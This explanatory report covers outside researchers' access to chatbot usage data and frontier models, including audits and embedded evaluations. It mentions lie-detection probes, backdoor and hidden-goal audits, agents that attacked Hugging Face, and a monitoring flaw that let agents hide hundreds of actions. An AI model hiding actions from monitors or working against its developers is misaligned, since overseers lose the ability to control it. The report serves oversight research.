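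Outsiders also get little information about safety flags, the warnings that a company's systems attach to suspicious conversations. Anthropic uses a version of Clio for safety work that can trace results back to individual accounts, but only a few employees can see those results. In 2024 it did publish some of its flagging system's mistakes, such as often flagging Dungeons & Dragons statistics as harmful and failing to flag translations of sexually explicit material. Outside researchers would need regularly published error rates to know whether such problems were getting better or worse.

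### Companies' reasons for withholding data

Privacy is a good reason not to publish raw conversations. People tell chatbots about their health, money and relationships, and removing names doesn't always hide who they are. Privacy is a weaker reason to withhold aggregate data. Before Anthropic released the pilot's results, it gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users. They couldn't, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. An attacker with more time and money might do better, but the test is evidence that companies can release useful data safely.

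After the Imperial test, Anthropic decided to substantially raise the minimum number of users in a cluster, which will hide more of the unusual behavior. For sensitive questions, companies could instead let approved researchers work with detailed records inside a secure facility, as some national statistics offices do with tax data. The review at OpenAI's offices was similar, but people's private chats would need stricter protection than records of a company's test agents.

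Trade secrets are also a real concern. Tamkin and colleagues say companies face competitive pressure to withhold usage data, even when releasing it would serve the public, because the data could reveal who their customers are. Charnock and colleagues add that details of internal AI use could expose a company's research plans and push its rivals to speed up. They suggest delaying publication, releasing only summaries, or giving the details to regulators and auditors in confidence. These measures work better for some questions than others. A company can report what share of conversations are about loneliness without revealing how many users it has, but a study of its largest business customers would be harder to anonymize.

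The liability argument is mostly about protecting the company. If its records show that a product harms people, publishing them could lead to lawsuits or new regulation. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies forced to publish everything might avoid looking for problems, so there is a case for keeping some reviews confidential. But a possible lawsuit over a real harm doesn't hurt the public the way a privacy breach does. A company that withholds data for this reason is avoiding the topic, even if universities do have more time for the research.

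Cost is the reason that matters most for comparative advantage, but the computing is cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that Clio could process 100,000 conversations for $48.81. At that rate, processing 250,000 conversations would have cost about $2,000 even if each of Stanford's 17 facets had required a separate run, though newer models and longer conversations could raise the cost.

Staff time is probably the larger burden. Anthropic called the pilot slow and resource-intensive, and its employees had to help design the studies, conduct legal reviews, check every cluster and read the drafts. In the worked example of the labor study, sharing was worthwhile if it took the company less than three researcher-months. The pilot took about half a year from start to publication, but that included three studies and setting up a new program. Anthropic hasn't said how many hours its staff spent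 on each study. A second round should take less time, since the agreements, instructions and privacy tests already exist.

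## What can outsiders learn without a company's cooperation?

Outsiders can read real chatbot conversations, survey users and run experiments without an AI company's help. They can learn a lot this way about common uses of AI and about how chatbots respond to different people. They have much more difficulty measuring rare harms or small effects, or telling how closely their sample resembles a company's users. European law may soon give some researchers access to ChatGPT's internal data, but as of September 2026 regulators hadn't approved any such application for any platform.

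### Chat logs from free chatbots

Researchers can collect conversations by running a chatbot themselves. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to let the team record and share their chats. The first release contained about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, and a larger one, WildChat-4.8M, continues to July 2025. LMSYS-Chat-1M is a similar collection of a million conversations with 25 models, gathered from a demo of a model called Vicuna and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), LMSYS-Chat-1M contains less background information than WildChat.

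Researchers can read the full text of conversations in WildChat, whereas the groups in Anthropic's pilot saw only descriptions of clusters. Having the full text matters for a study like *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), which used a random sample of 100,000 English WildChat conversations. Users don't complain about mistakes they don't notice, so someone has to read the chatbot's answers to find them.

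The main weakness is that nobody knows who the users are. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that WildChat required no account and didn't have the usual usage limits. It may therefore have attracted people with low incomes, people in countries that ban ChatGPT, and people who wanted explicit or prohibited content.

The way researchers collect chats also affects which topics appear in them. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for exploring chat collections, found a cluster of prompts for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat and a cluster about chemistry in LMSYS-Chat-1M. A researcher studying how often people ask chatbots about chemistry could get quite different answers from the two collections.

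One comparison with company data shows how large such biases can be. *AI Fiction in the Wild* cites Hicke and Tomlinson's finding that heavy users dominated WildChat more than they did a random sample of chats from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Free access with loose limits probably explains much of this, since someone who wanted thousands of image prompts had a good reason to use WildChat. But Copilot is also a different product, and people may ask a search engine's chatbot fewer questions anyway.

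Researchers could make a closer comparison by country. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) selected the WildChat-4.8M conversations labeled as Australian in their metadata, and OpenAI's Signals also has figures on topics and countries. The two sets of results could differ without either being wrong, because WildChat's visitors weren't using OpenAI's own app and the two sources may define topics differently.

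Despite its size, WildChat-4.8M also has gaps that make it less useful for studying harm. The public release leaves out conversations that a filter flagged as toxic, according to *Worth the Wait?* (2026). Its newest conversations are more than a year old, and researchers can't use it to study the effects of features that OpenAI built into its own app, such as ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats.

### Conversations that users donate

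Outsiders can also ask users to share their own records. ChatGPT users can download their full history, and the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to a copy of their personal data. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used this right to collect histories from 300 people. OpenAI had to give users their files but had no say in the research.

Donated histories let researchers follow the same people over time, which Anthropic's pilot didn't allow. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) analyzed the histories of 36 American undergraduates from December 2022 to January 2024. The students averaged 45 sessions of about 13 minutes each. The standard deviation was 66 sessions, more than the average, so a few students must have used ChatGPT far more than the rest. With 36 students, the margin of error for the average is about 22 sessions either way (1.96 × 66/√36). That assumes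 a random sample, but these students were recruited through flyers on one campus.

A later and much larger project, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), describes 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria, or about 162 per person. *Bowling with ChatGPT* counts more than 2.6 million users in WildChat-4.8M, or fewer than two conversations each. Part of this difference is real, since people who donate their histories tend to be regular users. But WildChat has no accounts, so researchers have to tell its users apart by scrambled IP addresses, and one person who chats at home and at work could be counted as two.

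People who donate their chats also differ from people who don't. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) used chat logs donated by 237 users of Character.AI, a service with chatbots that play characters. They donated through a browser extension that let them remove sensitive passages first. People were more likely to donate if they were single, had used chatbots for longer or told the chatbot more about themselves. They were less likely to donate if they used it more intensively or had higher wellbeing. The sample therefore had too many people who confided in a chatbot and too few of the most intensive users, so it's hard to guess whether the logs make companion chatbots look better or worse than they are.

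The team adjusted for this with a Heckman selection model, which first estimates each person's chance of donating from their survey responses. It then adds a term based on that chance to the main analysis, to account for unmeasured reasons for donating that also affect the result. This works best when researchers know of a factor that affects whether people donate but doesn't directly affect the result, and such factors are often hard to find.

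Donated transcripts also lack context. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 from Character.AI and Replika, another companion service, and kept 145 after removing short chats and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity. The transcripts don't record how users or the companies had configured each chatbot, so a reader can't tell whether a clingy reply came from the company's design or from a character a user had written.

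These histories are sensitive even without names. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* and *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) both study what someone could work out about donors from their chats. For the second paper, 212 people in India gave researchers their Google and YouTube histories along with their chats. Combining these records helps researchers understand how chatbots fit into people's lives, but it also makes a leak more dangerous.

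### Panels, surveys and official statistics

In a browsing panel, volunteers install software that records which websites they visit. Researchers can see how often people open a chatbot and where they go next, though usually not what they write. Panels tend to miss people who care a lot about privacy, as well as chats on devices without the software. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated systems, has asked how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many just read the AI-written summary. Panels suit this kind of question, but a panel can only estimate the answer for its members, while Google can calculate it for everyone.

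Surveys can include people who don't use AI, but they depend on respondents' memory and honesty. Participants in online surveys can now also get a chatbot to answer for them. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) investigated this by linking people's ChatGPT histories to their records on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. It found that such submissions were rare and came mostly from a small group.

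But that analysis covered only 15% of the people in an earlier study. Of those 2,884 people, 767 donated their ChatGPT histories, and the linked analysis used histories from 425 of them. People who regularly had ChatGPT fill in surveys would have good reason not to donate their histories, so the true rate may well be higher.

Official statistics drawn from tax and payroll records can cover nearly everyone in a country without relying on volunteers. But these records seldom show who used AI, so a fall in hiring that looks like an effect of AI could be due to high interest rates or a weak economy.

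Governments also have established ways to share such records. In France, a committee on statistical confidentiality handles nearly 750 requests a year and gives access to 579 administrative sources, according to Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS*. An economist studying jobs may therefore find it easier to get detailed government records than records of how workers use a chatbot.

### Experiments and test accounts

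Researchers can test whether a chatbot changes people by recruiting volunteers and randomly assigning some of them to use it, or to use it in a particular way, as in the 2025 trial of chatbot use and emotional reliance.

Outsiders have difficulty getting large enough samples. In part of *When Chatbots Accommodate*, 110 people talked once a week for four weeks to a chatbot that the researchers had set up with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model. An even split of 110 people into two groups would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, which is a large effect for something like loneliness. To have the same chance of detecting a tenth of a standard deviation, they would need about 3,100 people. A company with millions of users could enroll that many in an afternoon, though it might still have to wait months for slow effects to appear.

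Outsiders can sometimes study changes to a live product if someone other than an AI company runs it. *Worth the Wait?* examined compar:IA, a chatbot platform whose source code is public. Between March and May 2026, the platform reused some stored answers and generated others on the spot. The difference in waiting times let researchers study how people judged the answers. The results may not carry over to ChatGPT because its users have different habits and expectations.

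Researchers can use test accounts to pose as users. They might open two accounts that differ only in the user's stated age, send the same messages from each, and compare the replies. This requires no volunteers and puts no vulnerable person at risk. Invented users may not write like real ones, though using messages from WildChat or donated chats can reduce this problem. Test accounts also can't show how often real people have such conversations.

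### Terms of service and safe harbors

An AI company can make this kind of testing risky. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, safety researchers are often hindered by a company's terms of service or lose access after reporting a flaw. The brief draws on a 2024 paper that examined seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research.

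The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes a safe harbor, a promise by companies not to punish people for research done in good faith, even if the findings expose the company to criticism. In return, researchers would have to protect people's privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the service.

In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that helps firms find security flaws, launched a standard safe harbor for AI research (SiliconANGLE, *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor*, 2026). It protects researchers only if the company whose system they test adopts it, and it isn't clear that any leading AI developer has.

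Stanford HAI attributes companies' reluctance to a fear of exposing flaws in their products, which would be avoidance. But companies also have to stop real attackers, and a researcher who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon looks just like one. Registering researchers in advance would help companies tell them apart. If a company leaves a topic to outsiders because they can study it cheaply, it has little excuse for suspending them for studying it.

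Even a generous safe harbor would give researchers no usage data. For that, they need the company's agreement or a legal right.

### European rules for vetted researchers

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers such a right, but only for platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, making it the first AI chatbot with this status, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. The Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives January 2027 as the deadline for meeting the extra obligations. OpenAI had reported an average of 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million.

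Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two kinds of access. They can ask a platform directly for data that are already public, such as posts on a social network. This won't help much with ChatGPT, since most conversations are private. For internal data, they must first get a national regulator to vet them and their project. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, which will supervise ChatGPT together with the Commission, explains both routes in its *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025).

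It is unclear whether the DSA's rules cover ordinary chats with ChatGPT. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it both chats and searches the web. The Commission's designation of Snapchat covered the app's social network but not its private messages. Vermeulen and Lemoine think ChatGPT's chat function might still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If it doesn't, a researcher might be able to study which news sites ChatGPT recommends but not whether people become dependent on it.

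The research also has to concern a systemic risk. The Commission's list for ChatGPT includes effects on minors, mental wellbeing, elections and fundamental rights. A study of emotional dependence would fit easily, but a study of wages or hiring probably wouldn't unless it also concerned something like discrimination.

Getting approval to access platform data under the EU's Digital Services Act is hard. According to a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, summarized in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), applicants must be free of commercial interests, meet strict security standards, and show that they can't get the data elsewhere. They must apply separately for each platform, but they don't have to be based in the EU.

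DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok data on October 28, 2025, the day the application website opened, and received a rejection about 80 working days later. The team had failed five of the seven criteria, including proof of its independence from commercial interests, even though two of its members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure.

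Regulators had received 49 applications for vetted data access by May 19, 2026, some of them about AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In mid-September, Weller said that regulators hadn't approved any. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study Google's AI summaries, but AlgorithmWatch says only that it made a request. If someone applies for ChatGPT data in January 2027 and the decision again takes 80 working days, it will come in late April at the earliest.

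If the system works, it could provide information that surveys and donations cannot. Alliancy quotes a Commission official, Victor Alamercery, as saying that researchers had never before had access to this kind of internal data. It includes what individual users see and the results of platforms' tests of their algorithms, so researchers might learn what happened in experiments that a company ran on its own users. Alamercery acknowledged that relying on the platforms to supply the data is a weakness, and he suggested checking the data against other sources, such as transparency reports and court documents.

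Anthropic's Claude and other chatbots without a designation fall outside these rules, however much people use them for the same purposes.

### ChatGPT logs in court

Outsiders have obtained millions of private ChatGPT logs through a lawsuit. The New York Times, other newspapers and several authors are suing OpenAI for using their work without permission. They first asked for 120 million logs, and OpenAI offered 20 million. OpenAI later tried to hand over only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' work, but a magistrate judge ordered it to produce all 20 million, according to Jones Walker's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that order on January 5, 2026.

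The sample is 20 million random consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. It is about four times the size of WildChat-4.8M and comes from people who were using ChatGPT itself. Jones Walker says the sample is 0.5% of OpenAI's logs, which would imply a total of four billion, but also refers to "tens of billions" of logs, so the exact share is uncertain.

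OpenAI says that only the Times' outside lawyers in the case and the technical consultants they hire can read these chats. They can't publish the data outside the court process. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, the newspapers' experts planned to measure how often people ask ChatGPT about news. Other researchers might learn the result if it appears in a public filing, but they can't use the sample to study loneliness or work.

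In his order, Judge Stein accepted that users have a "sincere" interest in keeping their chats private. He found that the size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and the limits on who could see the chats protected that interest adequately. The ruling covered evidence that plaintiffs in a lawsuit had a legal claim to, so it doesn't oblige OpenAI to share anything with academics. But it weakens the argument that no outsider could safely work with individual conversations.

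The two sides are still fighting over the logs. In July 2026 the news organizations asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting some conversations and hiding tools that could search them (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI denied wrongdoing in August (Moreno 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). The requested penalties could stop OpenAI from relying on the sample in its defense. As of early November, the court hadn't decided the central question of whether OpenAI's use of the articles was legal (Rijo 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

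### Which questions remain out of reach

Outsiders' methods are strong for some questions about AI and society and nearly useless for others.

| Question | Best method without company help | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| How does a chatbot respond to a lonely teenager? | Test accounts | How often such conversations happen |
| How do a person's uses of ChatGPT change over a year? | Donated histories | People who stopped using it or won't share their chats |
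| Has hiring fallen in jobs that AI can do? | Official statistics | Which employers used AI |
| Does a month of daily chatbot use affect loneliness? | An experiment with volunteers | Small effects and slow ones |
| What share of users become dependent on a chatbot? | Surveys combined with donated histories | A reliable rate, especially if dependence is rare |
| Did a product update make users more dependent? | Donated histories from before and after | A comparison group that didn't get the update |

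Rare harms are hard for outsiders to study because their samples contain few cases. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in a thousand. A random sample of 1,057 people, the number left in the four-country donation project after researchers removed the lightest users, would have about a one in three chance of containing no cases (0.999^1,057 ≈ 0.35). Yet among 159 million people, that rate would mean 159,000 cases. WildChat is much larger than the donation sample, but it usually has too little of any one person's history to show dependence.

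Users also can't donate safety flags or records of a company's internal AI use, because they don't have them. Outside research on these subjects and on dependence will probably stay weak until companies share more or the law requires them to, but economists studying jobs can already do a good deal with public records.

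## How much access do outsiders get to the models themselves?

Anyone with an account can question a released chatbot, but the company decides who may test a model before release, run it without its filters or examine its internal workings. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic promised deeper access to a few organizations that check whether their models are safe, and OpenAI has begun to provide some of it. Researchers who study AI's effects on society got more usage data that year, but there is little sign that they gained deeper access to models.

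### From ordinary queries to model weights

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the company adjusts during training. When someone sends it text, the model calculates more numbers, called activations, layer by layer, and then a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. An ordinary user sees only the resulting text.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three levels. With black-box access, researchers send prompts and read the answers. They may get the model before release, checkpoints saved at different points in training, or a version that hasn't learned to refuse harmful requests. They may also see its raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while working out an answer. With grey-box access, researchers can also fine-tune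 the model (train it further on their own examples) and see some of the numbers behind its answers. White-box access gives them all the activations and much more control over fine-tuning. Researchers don't need a copy of the weights for any of this, since they can work through an API or at the company's offices.

The paper is about tests for dangerous abilities. The societal examples in the table are hypothetical.

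| Access | What it adds to safety research | What it could add to societal research |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Tests of the released product, filters included | Comparing the career advice a chatbot gives men and women |
| Early access | Finding dangers before the public is exposed to them | Measuring students' skills before a new tutoring model arrives |
| Versions without refusals or filters | Estimating what the model could do if someone got around its safeguards | Finding out whether the model or a filter makes it avoid a political topic |
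| Fine-tuning | Bringing out abilities that ordinary prompts miss | Making a more flattering and a less flattering version, and trying both on volunteers |
| Activations | Looking for internal signs of lying | Checking whether the model infers a user's age or income |
| A copy of the weights | Unlimited testing and modification | Repeating an experiment after the company has withdrawn the model |

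Testers also need information and time. Charnock and colleagues combine these with model access in Access Levels 1 to 3, which they match to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define it exactly. They interpret the minimum as Level 1, which is black-box access, basic information about the model and at least 20 business days. Level 2 adds fine-tuning and more detail about the company's own tests. Level 3 adds white-box access and full internal test reports. In January 2026 they thought Level 2 was "clearly within reach" for frontier companies, and they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They based the levels on what companies had made public, and they accept that people could read the code differently.

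Companies have reasons to limit access. Researchers have used a model's probabilities to work out details of its design, and a version that never refuses could help someone plan a cyberattack. Supervising visitors also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks as other industries do, with temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and supervised reading rooms.

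### How much access an audit needs

Deeper access helps with some questions more than others. To measure the difference, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied how deep into the audited model a probe's access went, how many queries it learned from, and how many adjustable numbers it contained, which was their measure of compute. They ran each combination 64 times and mapped which ones performed equally well. If a probe with many queries and little access does as well as one with few queries and more access, an auditor can make up for less of one with more of the other.

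The probes had three tasks:

1. **Estimate a fairness gap.** This is the absolute difference between a model's average prediction for one group and its average for another. The models were 1,650 small classifiers trained on artificial data.
2. **Catch a cheating developer.** The probe had to tell whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or its response to a different input. The models were again small classifiers.
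3. **Detect lies.** Four open-weight language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, had answered true-or-false questions after instructions either to be truthful or to deceive.

For the last two tasks, the score is the chance that a probe rates a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

| Task | With the model's output alone | Effect of deeper access | Effect of more queries | Effect of a larger probe |
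|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | Already accurate with 100 queries and a large probe | Cuts the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Cuts the error by 0.04 to 0.10, if the probe is fairly large | Cuts the error by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Cheating developer | About 0.50 | Adds about 0.19 in all | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Little, except for the smallest probes |
| Lies | 0.78 to 0.91, depending on the model | First visible layer adds 0.13, each further layer 0.01 or less | Adds 0.17 without inner layers, 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 |

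The fairness result is expected, because a gap between average outputs can be measured from the outputs alone. Suppose a chatbot screens job applications and accepts about half of them. The standard error of the measured gap is 10 percentage points with 50 test applications from each group, and one point with 5,000 from each. A researcher who wants a more precise estimate needs more queries, and access to the model's activations wouldn't help much.

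In lie detection, by contrast, a probe trained on 3,000 conversations without access to the model's inner layers scored 0.90 on average, slightly below the 0.92 of a probe trained on 100 conversations with access to one layer. A probe with both 3,000 conversations and one layer scored 0.98. But these probes were trained on only one kind of lie. On new kinds, even probes with full access and the most data averaged only 0.67, and for some kinds, more access made them worse. An auditor could therefore get excellent results on practice lies and still miss the lies they need to catch.

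Charnock and colleagues are more doubtful that one kind of access can replace another. They argue that some flaws, such as backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behavior), are very hard to find from outside, however much documentation an evaluator has. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, the Anthropic experiment from 2025, provides some evidence for this. Goyal and colleagues recount that a team with the weights and training data found the model's hidden goal, while a team with only API access didn't.

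The results may not carry over directly outside the laboratory. "Data" means queries to the model, not records of real users. "Compute" means the size of the probe, and the largest had 200,000 parameters, so the small benefit from bigger probes isn't evidence about the cost of running a frontier model. Goyal and colleagues also warn that their three tasks don't represent all audits. Still, many societal questions, like the fairness task, concern what a chatbot says to different people. For those questions, being able to run many queries would probably help an outsider more than access to the activations.

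### Who gets access, and on what terms

A few organizations get more access than the public does. OpenAI named five in its answers to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies on safety: the American and British government AI safety institutes and three private groups, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models.

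METR, for example, had what the taxonomy would call black-box access, and a generous form of it, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It could use the final model and a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards) through an API, which also let it read the raw chain of thought (METR, 2026). METR signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account.

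Outside testers have often had little time with a model. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and the British institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, whereas 20 business days is considered appropriate for most tests under the EU code. In a week, testers can run existing tests but have little time to design new ones or repeat those that failed. Longer access would either delay releases or mean testing a version that the company then changes.

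Government institutes have had some of the deepest access to safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the American and British institutes several versions of their filters, along with details of how the filters work and their known weaknesses. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, relies on voluntary agreements and deals largely with national security, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026). Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported that the Trump administration told companies in August 2026 that it wouldn't publish its new framework for voluntary reviews, so outside researchers can't easily find out what access the government asks for.

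Most academics use the public API, sometimes with free credits like those Anthropic gave for the Imperial College privacy test. Credits pay for queries, which suits research like the fairness task, but they don't give access to activations or unreleased models. Fellowships, such as the Anthropic Institute's, let a few people work alongside the company's own staff.

Public compute programs help with the shortage of compute, but not with access to closed models. The United States began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in 2024, which gives academics time on government and donated computers. With enough computer time, a university can run and modify a large open-weight model. Such programs are still far from closing the compute gap. Hatheway says academics still depend on partnerships with companies for compute, and that this affects which questions they ask.

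Researchers without a partnership may also have no good way to report what they find. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) wrote that many don't report flaws at all, or tell only one developer when several have the same problem. They proposed a standard report form and a center to send reports to every affected company.

### What open-weight models can replace

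Anyone can download an open-weight model, and a researcher with enough computing power then has every kind of access in the first table. The developer can't take the model back or review the findings. METR has three times tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without their involvement.

For research on methods, open-weight models are often as good as closed ones. Goyal and colleagues needed activations from large language models to study lie detection, and they got them from Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen without asking anyone's permission. To test whether flattery can make people dependent, a psychologist could likewise fine-tune an open model into a flattering companion and a blunter one, assign volunteers to each, and compare how dependent they become.

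A study of an open-weight model wouldn't show how dependent ChatGPT makes its users, because ChatGPT has its own personality, memory and interface. Results also vary among open models. Probes given only the replies scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Gemma, so a result from one open model may not hold for a closed one. Open-weight models are also a poor substitute when the question is what the most capable closed models can do.

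Evaluators sometimes need the developer's cooperation even when the weights will be public. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, METR reviewed the company's experiments on whether someone could fine-tune it for dangerous purposes, and made 17 recommendations (METR, 2025). Anyone could repeat such experiments after the release, but by then it would be too late for OpenAI to keep the weights private.

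### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), frontier companies committed to giving these evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. The argument for such access is that some risks depend on how a company uses and supervises its models internally, which nobody can test through an API. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least quarterly.

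OpenAI had already tried something similar. From July 21 to August 11, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research worked inside the company to examine how it monitors its own AI agents. Soni and Mehraj, in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, report that the two could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes. The pilot is good evidence that outsiders with deeper access find things the company has missed.

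On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and staff |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such an assessment |
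| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access", mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish |

These details come from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.

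The agreements allow much more access than METR had in June. OpenAI says they can cover source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. Goodfire's work may be the first time outsiders have used white-box methods on a leading company's closed models. But that work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it sounds more like contracting than auditing.

The assessors still have less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. The report, which Boise State Public Radio carried as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), adds that Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved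 list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Zvi thinks the four are good choices and is glad the program exists, but he concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before the company fired him, called the pledge an "overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning.

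Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. When Reuters reported on the program in October, Anthropic was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report it.

### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

Access does the public little good if evaluators can't publish what they find. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But in private talks, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as late as October 5, according to two unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. By October 8, Anthropic seemed to have shifted its position in talks with some evaluators.

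Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that returning evaluators control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over full reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may say whether it made major redactions.

OpenAI's earlier agreements were stricter. METR's June post needed OpenAI's approval. After the summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, but they said they expected more transparency in future.

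The companies' worry about trade secrets is reasonable, because evaluators who learn how one company trains its models could later work for a rival. Reuters reports that the two sides discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. These measures would protect secrets without restricting what a report may conclude. A harder problem arises when the same fact is both a trade secret and evidence of danger. If a model learned to deceive because of an unusual training method, a report that left out the method might not explain the risk.

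Apollo's agreement with OpenAI deals with part of this problem by letting Apollo tell readers where information is missing. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

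Evaluators may also hold back on their own. The Hugging Face investigators originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI and got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of their three visits. Goyal and colleagues note that the investigation was limited to seven agreed questions and that the investigators couldn't query the main model involved. METR and Redwood praised the access they eventually got and stood by their findings, but they acknowledged that fear of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

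More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter from evaluators that calls for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. The White House accord that leading AI executives signed in September 2026 includes independent evaluation but doesn't say how it should work.

### Access for societal research

All four of OpenAI's embedded assessments concern alignment, safeguards or monitoring, and none is about jobs, loneliness or education. The EU code's demands for outside access likewise apply to severe risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Charnock and colleagues take the code to cover harmful manipulation too, which comes closest to a societal question.

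Some evaluators define safety more broadly. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* includes behavior that may undermine users' wellbeing among the flaws Transluce looks for. An organization like that could examine emotional dependence if a company gave it the necessary access.

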